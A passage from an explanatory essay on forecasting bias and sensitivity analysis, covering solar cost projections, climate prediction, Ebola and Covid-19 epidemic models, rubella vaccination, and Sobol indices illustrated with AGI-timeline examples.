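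These errors changed what the models recommended. Felix Creutzig and colleagues, in *The underestimated potential of solar energy to mitigate climate change* (2017), observe that the IPCC's fifth assessment emphasised bioenergy and capturing carbon from smokestacks, and did not single out solar as strategically important. With updated costs, they found that solar could supply 30 to 50 percent of the world's electricity in 2050. The Potsdam Institute's *Solar energy underestimated by a factor of three* puts earlier estimates at 5 to 17 percent. Even the 30 percent figure comes from a run with pessimistic floor costs, so the cost floor explains only part of the earlier underestimate.

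Way and colleagues then forecast costs with a method they had tested on the histories of more than 50 technologies. They found that a rapid switch away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars compared with keeping them, even without counting climate damage. A modeller who set a high floor on solar's cost to avoid overselling it would have overstated the cost of cutting emissions.

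Prices could still hit real floors, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says in a Quartz article, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the raw material, became scarce. Gambhir also suggests why forecasts have been timid. Experts who predict an 80 percent fall in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room", even though solar prices have already fallen that fast.

### Erring on the side of least drama

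Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), think that a similar reluctance affects climate science as a whole. They looked at research that compared past projections with later observations and concluded that climate scientists, whom sceptics often accuse of alarmism, had more often underestimated how fast and how severe the changes would be. They call this "erring on the side of least drama". Their cases include Arctic ozone loss and the possible break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggest that professional norms such as restraint and moderation are a cause, because they make scientists ask for stronger evidence before announcing something dramatic.

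They define caution as leaning towards less alarming predictions, which is close to being cautious in claim and roughly the opposite of being protective. Some of the same researchers later argued in a Scientific American article, *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change*, that consistent underestimation is itself a bias. Oreskes and Lewandowsky (2015) make a related point in *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy*, arguing against people who think reticence protects scientists' credibility that reticence is more than a matter of style.

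The least-drama thesis fits some quantities much better than others. It fits the 2007 sea-level range but not global temperature, which is the IPCC's central forecast. Projections since 1990 had put warming between 1990 and 2005 at 0.15 to 0.3 °C per decade, and the IPCC reported in 2007 that the observed figure was about 0.2 °C, in the lower half of the range. A reader who raised every projection to correct for least drama would have made this one less accurate. The thesis also doesn't fit RCP8.5, at least as people used it, because they treated one of the most dramatic scenarios as "business as usual".

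A newer study by Galiani and colleagues seems to contradict Brysse and colleagues, but both could be right because they measured different things. Galiani and colleagues used three AI systems to score how the wording of the IPCC's findings changes from the technical chapters to the policy summaries and then to the news. PJ Media's *The IPCC Exaggerates Climate Catastrophe* (2026), an article on a right-wing American site, quotes their finding of "a consistent amplification bias" over 33 years and six rounds of reports. Brysse and colleagues instead compared predictions with what happened. A technical chapter could underestimate ice loss even if its summary states the finding more strongly than the chapter does.

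Solar power suggests a version of the thesis that might hold up better. Forecasters were also too timid about the fall in solar prices, which was dramatic good news. If experts dislike predicting large changes of any kind, they will tend to underestimate whatever is changing fast. Whether this makes their forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on the quantity.

### Scenarios and storylines

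The IPCC now uses several emissions scenarios instead of a single fixed assumption. Its 2021 report has five illustrative scenarios, built on different accounts of how societies might develop. CO2 emissions roughly double by mid-century in the highest-emissions scenario and fall below zero in the lowest. This lets readers see how each assumption affects the result without requiring physical scientists to predict politics.

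In general the IPCC attaches no likelihood to these scenarios. This keeps a disputed judgement out of the physics, but it leaves users to decide for themselves which scenarios are plausible. That is how RCP8.5 became "business as usual". A planner who wants an expected value has to get the probabilities elsewhere, for example from studies of current policies.

For processes that nobody can model well, the 2021 report adds "low-likelihood, high-impact storylines". A storyline is a physically consistent account of how something bad could unfold, such as the rapid collapse of ice cliffs in Antarctica, without a precise probability. The 2-metre sea-level figure comes from one of these storylines. The report treats abrupt changes in ocean currents and warming well above its main range in a similar way.

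The 2007 projections included the poorly understood part of the ice loss in the main range at a constant rate, with a warning in the accompanying text. The 2021 sea-level chart showed it as a separate line. A council building a seaside car park can plan for the likely range and repair the tarmac if that range turns out to be wrong, while the owners of a nuclear power station on the same coast can look at the 2-metre line and leave room to raise the wall.

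## Epidemic models: people respond to what is forecast

A projection of an epidemic can change the epidemic, because frightened people stay at home and governments send help, whereas a projection of sea level has no effect on the ice.

The simplest epidemic model sorts people into *susceptible*, *infected* and *recovered*, and assumes that the recovered are immune. If each infected person has 0.5 infectious contacts a day for five days, they infect 2.5 others on average at the start, when everyone is susceptible. This average is the *basic reproduction number*, R₀. Later, some contacts are with immune people, so the current reproduction number R is R₀ times the share of people still susceptible. Cases rise while R is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. With an R₀ of 2.5, R reaches 1 when 60 percent of people are immune, because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. The general formula for this *herd immunity threshold*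 is 1 − 1/R₀.

If a model holds behaviour fixed, the number of contacts per day never changes, and the epidemic can end only by running out of susceptible people. In reality people could also end it by cutting their contacts by 60 percent, even if nobody were immune. If more infections lead people to have fewer contacts, a model that omits this response will overstate the epidemic. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the Imperial College epidemiologist Neil Ferguson says that models typically treat behaviour as constant apart from the effects of interventions. Very few try to predict other changes, largely because nobody understands them well enough to quantify them.

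### Ebola in 2014

By the end of August 2014, health authorities had counted 3,685 cases of Ebola in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In September, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, which projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. They stated that the projection assumed no additional interventions and no changes in community behaviour, such as safer burials. Cases were doubling roughly every 20 days. In the model, there were about 8,000 cases at the end of September, and a little over six doublings would bring that to 550,000.

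WHO (2016) reported 28,616 cases for the whole epidemic, including Guinea. This total counts only reported cases, so the fair comparison is with 550,000, not the better-known 1.4 million. Even the lower figure was about 19 times too high.

Most other modellers who held the response fixed made the same kind of error. In *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, Chretien and colleagues reviewed 22 forecasts that assumed no measures beyond those already in place, and 18 were too high. Error grew by 29 percent with each extra week forecast ahead. Error was 90 percent lower in models that restrained growth, for example by letting transmission decay over time. This fits the evidence from Armstrong and colleagues that damping a trend usually improves a forecast.

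Damping can also be too strong. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, a paper from the autumn of 2014, fitted Liberia's Ebola cases to a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The fit correctly indicated that exponential growth there was over, but it put total infections at only 0.1 to 0.12 percent of the population, or about 4,300 to 5,200 people. Liberia eventually reported more than 10,000 cases.

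### 510,000 deaths in Britain

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, projected that if nobody did anything in response to Covid-19, 81 percent of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. It assumed an R₀ of 2.4 and that 0.9 percent of infected people would die.

The report calls the absence of both control measures and spontaneous changes in behaviour "unlikely". Its introduction adds that people would very probably change their behaviour even without government orders. So 510,000 deaths was not the expected outcome.

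The figure was not an upper bound either. It excluded the extra deaths that would follow when hospitals ran out of room, although the model projected that demand for critical care would peak at more than 30 times the supply. This omission lowered the estimate, while holding behaviour fixed raised it. The total would also have been higher, at 550,000, with an R₀ of 2.6.

Ferguson and colleagues apply the word "conservative" to a different part of the model, describing their assumptions about each control measure as "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)". For instance, they assume that only half of households comply with quarantine and that contacts double within those that do. Such pessimism is cautious if a government wants to know whether mild measures would keep hospitals running. But the report concludes that mild measures would not be enough, and pessimistic assumptions favour that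 conclusion. An a fortiori argument would have assumed that the measures work well. The conclusion would probably have held under more optimistic assumptions, since even the best package of milder measures left peak demand for critical care eight times above capacity and about 250,000 people dead in Great Britain.

The do-nothing figure is more misleading as a baseline. With an R₀ of 2.4, the strategies that aimed to push R below 1 led to between 8,700 and 98,000 deaths over two years, depending on the measures and how early they began. *The coronavirus response*, a critique of the Imperial models, calls this layout "without-and-with interventions". A reader who subtracts these deaths from the do-nothing figure will credit the government with every life saved, including those that people would have saved by staying at home voluntarily.

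### Failed forecasts or successful warnings

In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, the philosopher Schroeder (2021) distinguishes between a *forecast*, a claim about what will happen, and a *conditional projection*, a claim about what would happen if some condition held. The condition need not be likely. In his witness statement, Ferguson makes nearly the same distinction, between "what will" and "what if" questions, and adds that infectious disease forecasts typically reach only a few weeks ahead.

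The CDC's figure was a bad forecast. Martin Meltzer, who led the work, did use the word "forecasts" when he told a reporter, "Our forecasts are based on the idea that nothing will change." According to Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*, he left out the aid effort because its effect was hard to predict. That is understandable, but it doesn't make zero a good estimate of the effect. Someone who had ordered hospital beds for 550,000 patients would have wasted a lot of money.

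The CDC forecast worked better as a warning than as a prediction. The same study showed that if about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or otherwise safely isolated by late December, the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January. Each month of delay would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues write in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that these results helped persuade CDC leaders and US officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. By March 2015, ten countries had given about $2.2 billion. Meltzer told Popular Science that his team "very much hoped that we would be wrong".

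It is hard to say how much credit the warning deserves. The modellers were reviewing their own work, and they had noted in their original study that the United States and international organisations had already announced commitments. People in West Africa may also have done much to slow the epidemic themselves. The modellers estimated that only about 55 percent of patients were in treatment units or safer community settings between late September and the end of October. That was well short of 70 percent, yet exponential growth in Liberia had stopped by then. Colin Brown, an infectious disease specialist quoted by Popular Science, thinks we don't know what would have happened without the international response.

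People don't always act on a frightening number, either. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew that up to 80 percent of people would be infected in the reasonable worst case, but they still failed to act with urgency. The Inquiry's chair calls February 2020 "a lost month".

Schroeder explains why someone deciding on a policy needs projections. A forecast of deaths in California has to guess whether the governor will impose restrictions, so it is little use to a governor who is trying to decide. The governor needs one projection with restrictions and another without. A hospital manager buying ventilators, who has no say over restrictions, needs the forecast. (AI forecasts can run into the same problem, if companies or regulators act on them.)

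This defence can excuse almost any error, because some condition nearly always fails. The best protection is to test a projection while its condition still roughly holds. Meltzer and Atkins's team did this with about two weeks of new data and found that their model was 8.8 percent too high for Liberia and 7.6 percent too low for Sierra Leone. That supports the model's short-term growth rate but provides little evidence about its accuracy for January, and the team suggested that projecting only about three months ahead might be better.

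### A death curve with a fixed shape

In spring 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, erred in the opposite direction. Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020) reports that in late March, IHME expected US deaths to peak on 15 April and total 81,114 by August. In early April, it lowered the total to about 60,000 and predicted that the first wave would be over in May. By the end of May, 107,000 Americans had died of COVID-19.

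IHME's early model fitted a curve to daily deaths in each American state, based on the general shape of the curves from places the virus had reached earlier. It didn't simulate infection. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, compare this to Farr's law, an old rule that epidemics rise and fall along a bell curve. But many different bell curves fit the early part of an epidemic about equally well, and they can give very different end dates and death tolls.

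The choice of places made the problem worse. The most complete curve came from Hubei, the Chinese province where the pandemic began, and China had imposed severe restrictions after only 17 deaths. South Korea, where deaths had also already peaked, tested widely and isolated cases early. Fitting these curves to an American state built in a similar decline, whether or not people there took similar measures. Theo Vos of IHME told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that the team was becoming more confident in the shape of the curve.

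Jewell and colleagues also object to how people read the model's uncertainty ranges. Many took the upper end as the worst case, although the model implied that less than 5 percent of people would be infected. If more were infected, deaths could exceed the upper end. The central estimates were also unstable. Over three days, IHME's projection for New York rose from 10,243 deaths to 15,546.

The CDC's Ebola model and IHME's model both held behaviour fixed, but the CDC's assumed no further response and IHME's assumed a strong and lasting one. Assuming that "behaviour will follow the usual pattern" can therefore produce a forecast that is far too high or far too low, depending on whose behaviour the modeller takes as usual.

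Schroeder argues in IHME's defense that its figure was also a conditional projection. According to the heading on its website, the projections assumed "full social distancing through May 2020", meaning that every state would close schools and non-essential businesses and order people to stay at home. Since many states never did so, the 107,000 deaths don't prove the model wrong. On this reading, 60,000 deaths was a best case, and Americans should have found it alarming. Instead, the White House cited it when recommending a short extension of much weaker measures.

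This is a reasonable reading of the heading, but IHME encouraged the other reading. Schroeder acknowledges that its director said "We were willing to make a forecast", and that it offered the model to hospitals for planning. Jewell and colleagues also object that the model assumed distancing would work equally well everywhere, which the defence doesn't answer. *Estimating behavioural relaxation induced by COVID-19 vaccines in the first months*, a later study of four regions, suggests that the effect varied, estimating that restrictions prevented 88 percent of deaths in British Columbia but only 35 percent in São Paulo.

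### When some people have more contacts than others

The simple model also holds contacts fixed *across* people by giving everyone the same number. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) relaxed this assumption in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*. They divided the population into six age groups that mix at different rates. Within each group, half the people had a normal number of contacts, a quarter had half that number, and a quarter had double.

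With an R₀ of 2.5, the simple formula gives a herd immunity threshold of 60 percent. The share that had to be infected fell to 56 percent when Britton and colleagues added age groups, 46 percent when they added activity levels instead, and 43 percent when they added both. Sociable people tend to catch the virus early and would also have passed it to the most others, so their immunity slows the spread more than other people's does. In the model, when the population reaches the threshold, 72 percent of the most active people aged 20 to 39 have been infected, compared with 15 percent of the least active people over 60.

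Assuming that everyone has the same number of contacts overstates how many people must be infected before an epidemic dies down. The estimate is 60 percent instead of 43, a difference of 1.7 million infections in a country of 10 million. If a government vaccinates people at random, however, the threshold in this model is still 60 percent, because random vaccination doesn't reach the most sociable people first.

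A government waiting for infections to produce herd immunity would be safer planning on 60 percent. If it relied on 43 percent and the true figure were higher, it would lift restrictions too soon and face a second wave. Britton and colleagues call their result an illustration, not a best estimate, and they chose the activity levels arbitrarily. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér studied a related effect, that some people are more susceptible than others, and consider it almost impossible to measure (*A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, 2023).

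Britton and colleagues still assume that each person's level of social activity stays fixed. If sociable people became less so and others took their place, as when students settle down and new ones arrive, some of the immunity would end up among people with few contacts, and the threshold would probably move back towards 60 percent. They mention changing activity levels as a possible extension and say the effect is unknown.

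Their simulations also show that stricter measures aren't always safer. When all restrictions ended on 30 June, the most severe ones led to more total infections than moderate ones. The severe measures had left so many people susceptible that a large second wave followed, and infections went well past the threshold before the wave stopped. Lifting restrictions gradually can prevent this.

### Vaccines and the age of infection

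Economists who evaluate vaccines often use a *static* model, which holds an unvaccinated person's yearly risk of infection at its present level. In a *dynamic* model, the risk depends on how many people are infected, as it does in the susceptible-infected-recovered model. The static model leaves out herd protection, which is the fall in unvaccinated people's risk when vaccinated people pass on fewer infections. Evaluators therefore tend to call its results conservative, reasoning that a vaccine worth its price without herd protection must be worth even more with it.

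This closely resembles the claim that an AI forecast is conservative because it holds compute fixed. In both cases, the modeller omits a feedback and assumes that including it could only strengthen the conclusion.

In *Dynamic Transmission Modeling*, a set of guidelines for health economists, Pitman and colleagues (2012) accept the argument within limits. They allow a static model if it already shows the vaccine to be cost-effective and the effects it omits would make the vaccine more cost-effective. They also allow one when vaccination hardly affects transmission. Vaccinating tourists against hepatitis A, for example, does little to change the risk in the countries they visit. Otherwise they recommend a dynamic model.

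The missing effects can be harmful, because herd protection prevents some infections but delays others. Rubella is usually mild in children, but if a woman catches it early in pregnancy, it can leave her baby deaf, blind or with a damaged heart. A girl who escapes rubella at six because fewer classmates have it may catch it at 25, while pregnant.

Suppose people live to 75 and, without a vaccine, catch rubella at nine on average (these are round figures). At any time, about 9/75 of the population, or 12 percent, is susceptible. If the disease circulates steadily, each case leads to one new case on average, which requires the susceptible share to stay at 12 percent. Now suppose doctors vaccinate 40 percent of infants. Only the other 60 percent are ever susceptible, so they must stay susceptible for 15 years on average, instead of nine, to make up the same 12 percent of the population.

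The table shows how this affects the number of women infected between the ages of 20 and 40 per 1,000 girls born. The static model keeps the yearly risk at one in nine, while the dynamic model lets it fall as the average age rises.

| Infants vaccinated | Static model | Dynamic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97 | 97 |
| 40 percent | 58 | 116 |
| 60 percent | 39 | 97 |
| 70 percent | 29 | 75 |
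| 90 percent | 10 | 0 |

At 40 percent vaccination coverage, total rubella infections fall by about 40 percent, but infections among women of childbearing age rise by about a fifth. The static model predicts that infections among these women also fall by 40 percent. It is still too optimistic at 60 and 70 percent coverage. At 90 percent, coverage exceeds the herd immunity threshold of 88 percent, so rubella dies out. The static model is conservative in the way evaluators intend only at this level.

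Neither model accounts for people becoming less careful once a vaccine arrives. *Estimating behavioural relaxation* set out to measure this behaviour for Covid-19. If people can avoid a disease by keeping their distance, this behaviour would make even a dynamic model too optimistic.

The rubella problem occurred in Greece. Around 1975, doctors there began vaccinating one-year-olds without a policy to reach high coverage, and fewer than half of children got the vaccine throughout the 1980s. Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam reported in the *British Medical Journal* in 1999 that the share of pregnant women who were susceptible gradually rose, and that an epidemic in 1993 infected more young adults than in any previous epidemic year. Doctors confirmed that 25 babies were born with rubella damage, probably the country's largest such outbreak since 1950. A static model would have predicted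 that vaccinating even a few children could only reduce the number of such births.

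## Replacing an uncertain quantity with one value: what sensitivity analysis shows

Modellers went wrong by holding water vapour, social contacts and the risk of rubella fixed when these changed in reality. A forecaster can also go wrong with a quantity that really is constant, by using a best guess for its unknown value.

Suppose AGI is 12 OOMs of effective compute away, and effective compute will grow at either 0.4 or 1.2 OOMs a year, with equal probability. A forecaster who uses the average rate, 0.8, concludes that AGI is 15 years away. But AGI takes 30 years at the slow rate and 10 at the fast rate, so the average wait is 20 years.

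The single rate makes the average date five years too early, so the forecast looks alarmist, but it also hides the risk that AGI arrives early. If a government needs 12 years to write and test safety rules, there is a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives two years before they are ready. The 15-year forecast implies that the rules will be ready three years before AGI.

### Jensen's inequality

The average date is wrong because the wait is 12 divided by the growth rate, and division treats fast and slow rates unequally. Slowing down from 0.8 to 0.4 adds 15 years, while speeding up from 0.8 to 1.2 saves only 5. On a graph, the wait is a *convex* function of the rate, meaning that the curve bends upwards. Jensen's inequality covers all such functions. If f is convex and X is uncertain, then

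average of f(X) ≥ f(average of X).

If the curve bends downwards, the inequality points the other way. If it is a straight line, the two sides are equal.

For a wait like this one, the error is roughly the single-rate forecast times (s/m)², where m is the mean growth rate and s is its standard deviation. That is 15 × (0.4/0.8)², or 3.75 years, somewhat less than the true error of 5. If the two possible rates were 0.7 and 0.9, the error would be only about three months. So a forecaster who knows an input fairly precisely can often ignore Jensen's inequality, but AI forecasters seldom know their inputs that well.

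The direction of the error depends on the output. Fixing the growth rate at 0.8 makes the average date of AGI too early but the average amount of compute too low. After ten years, effective compute will have grown either 10⁴-fold or 10¹²-fold, which averages about 5 × 10¹¹. At the fixed rate it grows 10⁸-fold, about 5,000 times less.

A forecaster could correct the average wait by using a growth rate of 0.6, which gives 20 years, but that forecast still implies no chance of AGI within 12 years. If only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction, using the input's median instead of its mean gives the median date. That date still doesn't show how early AGI might come. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn has criticised Bio Anchors for using fixed rates.

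### Changing one input at a time

Forecasters who publish a single best guess often add a *sensitivity analysis*, which examines how the output changes when the inputs change. In the most familiar kind, *one-at-a-time* analysis, the forecaster moves each input in turn to the bottom and top of its range, while holding the others at their best guesses, and records the output. Davidson tested his takeoff model partly in this way.

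Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, explain the appeal. If only one input has moved, any change in the output must come from that input. The model is also less likely to crash than when many inputs move together. (They count the crashes as an advantage of moving everything, because they expose mistakes in the code.)

Suppose now that the distance to AGI is uncertain too, and lies between 8 and 16 OOMs. The table gives the years until AGI.

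| Growth per year | 8 OOMs away | 12 OOMs away | 16 OOMs away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 OOMs | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.8 OOMs | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 1.2 OOMs | 6.7 | 10 | 13.3 |

One-at-a-time analysis covers only the middle row and the middle column, so the forecaster would report a range of 10 to 30 years. The full range is 6.7 to 40 years. Anyone who treated 10 years as the earliest possible date would put that date more than three years too late, even though the forecaster had tried both extremes of both inputs.

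Part of the problem is that the inputs *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. An extra 4 OOMs adds 10 years at the slow rate but only 3.3 at the fast one. One-at-a-time analysis can miss these effects entirely. Let Y = X₁ × X₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. X₁ could be an investor's holding in a company, negative if she is betting against it, and X₂ the change in the share price. The analysis starts at the centre of both ranges, where she holds nothing and the price doesn't move. She makes no profit if only the price changes, because she has no shares, or if only her holding changes, because the price is flat. The analysis would therefore find that neither input matters, although her profit can be anything from −1 to 1. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive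 only for particular combinations of inputs.

One-at-a-time analysis also explores very few of the possible combinations of inputs, as Saltelli and Annoni (2010) showed geometrically in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*. With two inputs, every combination is a point in a square, and with three, a point in a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points she tries lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. The ball's share of the space falls from 79 percent with two inputs, where it is a circle, to 52 percent with three and 0.25 percent with ten.

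Even that overstates how much she explores, since she moves only along a few straight lines inside the ball. But the unexplored space matters only if the model behaves differently there. If a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, moving the inputs separately reveals everything about it. Most AI forecasting models aren't like that, because they multiply growth factors and divide distances by rates.

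### Sobol indices

*Global* sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs at once. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws thousands of random combinations, runs the model on each, and works out how much of the spread in the results comes from each input. A common measure of spread is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean.

*Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up this variance. If V stands for variance and E for an average, the *first-order index* of an input Xᵢ is

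Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y).

To calculate the first-order sensitivity index of Xᵢ, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, lets everything else vary and takes the average output. She repeats this for the other values of Xᵢ and measures how much the averages vary. The index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if she learned the true value of Xᵢ.

The *total index* also includes the input's interactions:

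Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / V(Y).

This time she fixes every input except Xᵢ, measures how much the output still varies, and averages that over all the settings of the other inputs. The index is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if she learned the value of every input except Xᵢ.

In the investor example, we assume that the holding X₁ and the price change X₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For any fixed holding, gains and losses cancel out and the average profit is zero. This average doesn't vary with the holding, so the holding's first-order index is 0. To get its total index, we fix the price change and let the holding vary. The variance of the profit is then X₂²/3. Since X₂² averages 1/3, the mean variance is 1/9. The overall variance of the profit Y is also 1/9, so the total index is 1. The price change has the same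 two indices, so all of the variance in profit comes from the interaction between the two inputs.

If the four corners of the table in the AGI example are equally likely, the waits of 6.7, 13.3, 20 and 40 years have a variance of about 156. The average wait is 30 years at one growth rate and 10 years at the other. These two averages have a variance of 100, so the first-order index of the growth rate is 100/156, or 64 percent.

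| Input | First-order index | Total index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rate | 64% | 71% |
| Distance to AGI | 29% | 36% |

The remaining 7 percent comes from the interaction between them. It counts towards both total indices, so they add up to more than 100 percent.

### When a forecaster may freeze an input

The first-order index helps the forecaster decide what to research first. In this example, measuring the growth rate would reduce the uncertainty more than measuring the distance. The forecaster needs the total index to decide which inputs to freeze, which statisticians call *factor fixing*. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives the rule that an input with a small total index can safely be set to any reasonable constant. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) likewise calls an input non-influential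 if its total index is close to zero.

A first-order index of zero isn't enough to justify fixing a variable. Someone who relied on it might fix the investor's holding at zero, and the model would then predict no profit or loss however much the price changed.

An input that passes the test doesn't need a conservative value, because nearly any value in its range gives the same forecast. If the forecaster feels a need for a cautious value, the input probably matters too much to fix. This applies to forecasts meant to show the whole uncertainty. A forecaster who only wants a bound can still fix an influential input at its extreme, if the conditions for a true bound hold.

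Indices calculated from random samples are never exactly zero, so "close to zero" needs a standard. Sumner and White (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis of tuberculosis transmission models*, calculate the index of a dummy input that has no effect on the model. They treat a real input as non-influential if they can't distinguish its index from the dummy's.

An input that can safely be fixed when forecasting one output may matter a great deal for another. Suppose the AGI example also includes a 1 percent chance of a discovery that halves the wait. The discovery's total index for the date of AGI is below 1 percent, so fixing it has little effect on a forecast of the date. But AGI can't arrive within five years without the discovery and has a 1 in 4 chance of doing so with it, which makes the overall chance 1 in 400. For the question of whether AGI will arrive within five years, the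 discovery's total index is 99 percent. Someone preparing for an unlikely early arrival would be fixing the input that matters most.

Sumner and White found a milder version of this in a model of a mass screening programme for tuberculosis. Nearly all the uncertainty in the fall in cases over ten years came from the inputs that describe preventive treatment. Over one year, the accuracy of the test for active disease and the speed at which old infections turn into illness also mattered. Saltelli and colleagues therefore advise analysts to focus on the question the model is meant to answer.

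The indices also depend on the ranges the analyst chooses. If the forecaster in the AGI example is sure that growth will be between 0.7 and 0.9 OOMs a year, and again uses only the two ends of each range, the total index of the growth rate drops from 71 percent to about 14 percent. An overconfident forecaster can therefore make an important input look almost safe to fix at one value. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) points out that analysts often can't settle on one distribution for the inputs of models that combine climate and the economy. Saltelli and colleagues also warn of deliberate distortion in disputes over regulation, where companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty to deter new rules and regulators tend to play it down.

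The simple reading of the indices also assumes that the inputs are independent. If algorithmic progress slows when compute growth does, as it might during a freeze, low values of both will tend to occur together. An analyst who samples them independently will generate too many unlikely combinations and too few likely ones.

### Errors that every run shares

All these methods deal with *parameter uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the numbers in a model. *Structural uncertainty* is about the model's equations, including which causes they leave out. *Mathematical Modelling and Tuberculosis*, a review of the field, notes that sensitivity and uncertainty analyses don't address structural uncertainty.

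Suppose that AI will speed up AI research enough to halve every wait in the AGI table, and that the forecaster's model omits this effect. The true range is then 3.3 to 20 years instead of 6.7 to 40. The Sobol indices are the same with or without the effect, because each index is a ratio of two variances and halving every output divides both by four. The forecaster therefore can't detect the omission by running the model more times.

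The safety model for Yucca Mountain, a proposed American store for radioactive waste, had 286 sub-models. According to slides by Saltelli on the NUSAP website, it relied on the rock having low permeability, so that water would take a long time to seep down to the waste. Then evidence emerged that could raise the permeability figure by a factor of 10,000. Varying the other inputs, however thoroughly, could not have shown that this figure might be wrong.

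Even the length of a model's time step can change its results. DICE, a widely used model of climate and the economy, originally used ten-year steps. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) reports that this could make the optimal carbon tax up to about 50 percent higher than in a version with one-year steps. An analyst who varied only the economic and climate parameters would not have noticed this effect.

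Analysts can sometimes test a model's structure as well as its parameters. In *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon*, Smith, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2023) replaced the climate part of DICE with a different climate model and compared the versions. Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis therefore go a little too far when, in a book that Saltelli and colleagues quote, they call it "a meaningless pursuit" to measure the sensitivity of a parameter in a wrong model.

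Sumner and White treated the structure of their tuberculosis model as an uncertain input. In one version, everyone who catches the infection first passes through a stage with a high risk of illness. In the other, some people go straight to a low-risk stage. Both versions fit equally well to data on how soon people fall ill, so each had a 50 percent chance of being used in any run. With tuberculosis at its average worldwide level, the choice of version hardly mattered. At the much higher level found in the Philippines, it accounted for about 10 percent of the variance in the ten-year fall in cases.

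They also compared two accounts of how an earlier infection protects people. It might make them less likely to catch tuberculosis again, or less likely to fall ill if they do. In the Philippines, this choice mattered mainly through its interactions with other inputs, so a first-order index would have understated its importance. The method is better than ignoring uncertainty about the model's structure, but it covers only the alternatives that someone has thought of and written into the model.

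### How often published analyses fall short

To see how well modellers follow this advice, Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. About 34 percent varied inputs one at a time, 41 percent used a global method, and 25 percent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for linear models, but only 7 percent of the models were clearly linear.

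The share of papers that fail depends on how one treats the doubtful ones. The abstract gives 42 percent and the conclusion "up to 65%". If every model whose linearity was unclear had been linear, the share would still be over 20 percent. UABDivulga reports 96 percent for 2014, from an earlier study that searched papers for the names of global methods. Saltelli and colleagues consider that approach rougher and think it probably misses some papers that used simpler global methods.

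The word "false" in the review's title is stronger than its evidence supports. The review checked methods but did not rerun the models, so some of the criticised papers may have reached the right conclusions. Still, these were among the most cited papers in their fields, and other researchers copy them.

Researchers may do sensitivity analysis poorly partly because a proper analysis can be embarrassing. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's suggestion that researchers avoid such methods because they openly show how uncertain the results are. If a cost-benefit study finds that a project might make a large profit or an equally large loss, the client may not want to hear it. An AI forecaster who reports "7 to 40 years" could face the same reaction.

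Epidemic modellers have improved unevenly. *Modeling of Novel Diagnostic Strategies for Active Tuberculosis*, a systematic review, found that 14 of 16 transmission studies included a sensitivity analysis, but only six varied two or more inputs at once. *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status on COVID-19*, a recent study of South Korea, still varies one parameter at a time while holding the others at baseline. Where reliable data for a parameter are lacking, it assumes a range of 25 percent either side of the baseline value. By contrast, *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) calculates both first-order and total indices and treats a large gap between them as a sign of strong interactions. Climate economists have used these indices for longer. *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment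 models* (Butler, Reed and colleagues, 2014) applied them to three policy scenarios in the DICE model.

Sobol indices can require too many model runs to be practical. Calculating them takes N(k + 2) runs, where N is the sample size and k is the number of inputs. Sumner and White had 20 inputs and needed samples of 2,500, which meant 55,000 runs. They cut this to 17,500 by sorting the inputs into five groups and calculating an index for each group. That many runs is easy for a simple model but may be impossible for one that takes hours per run.

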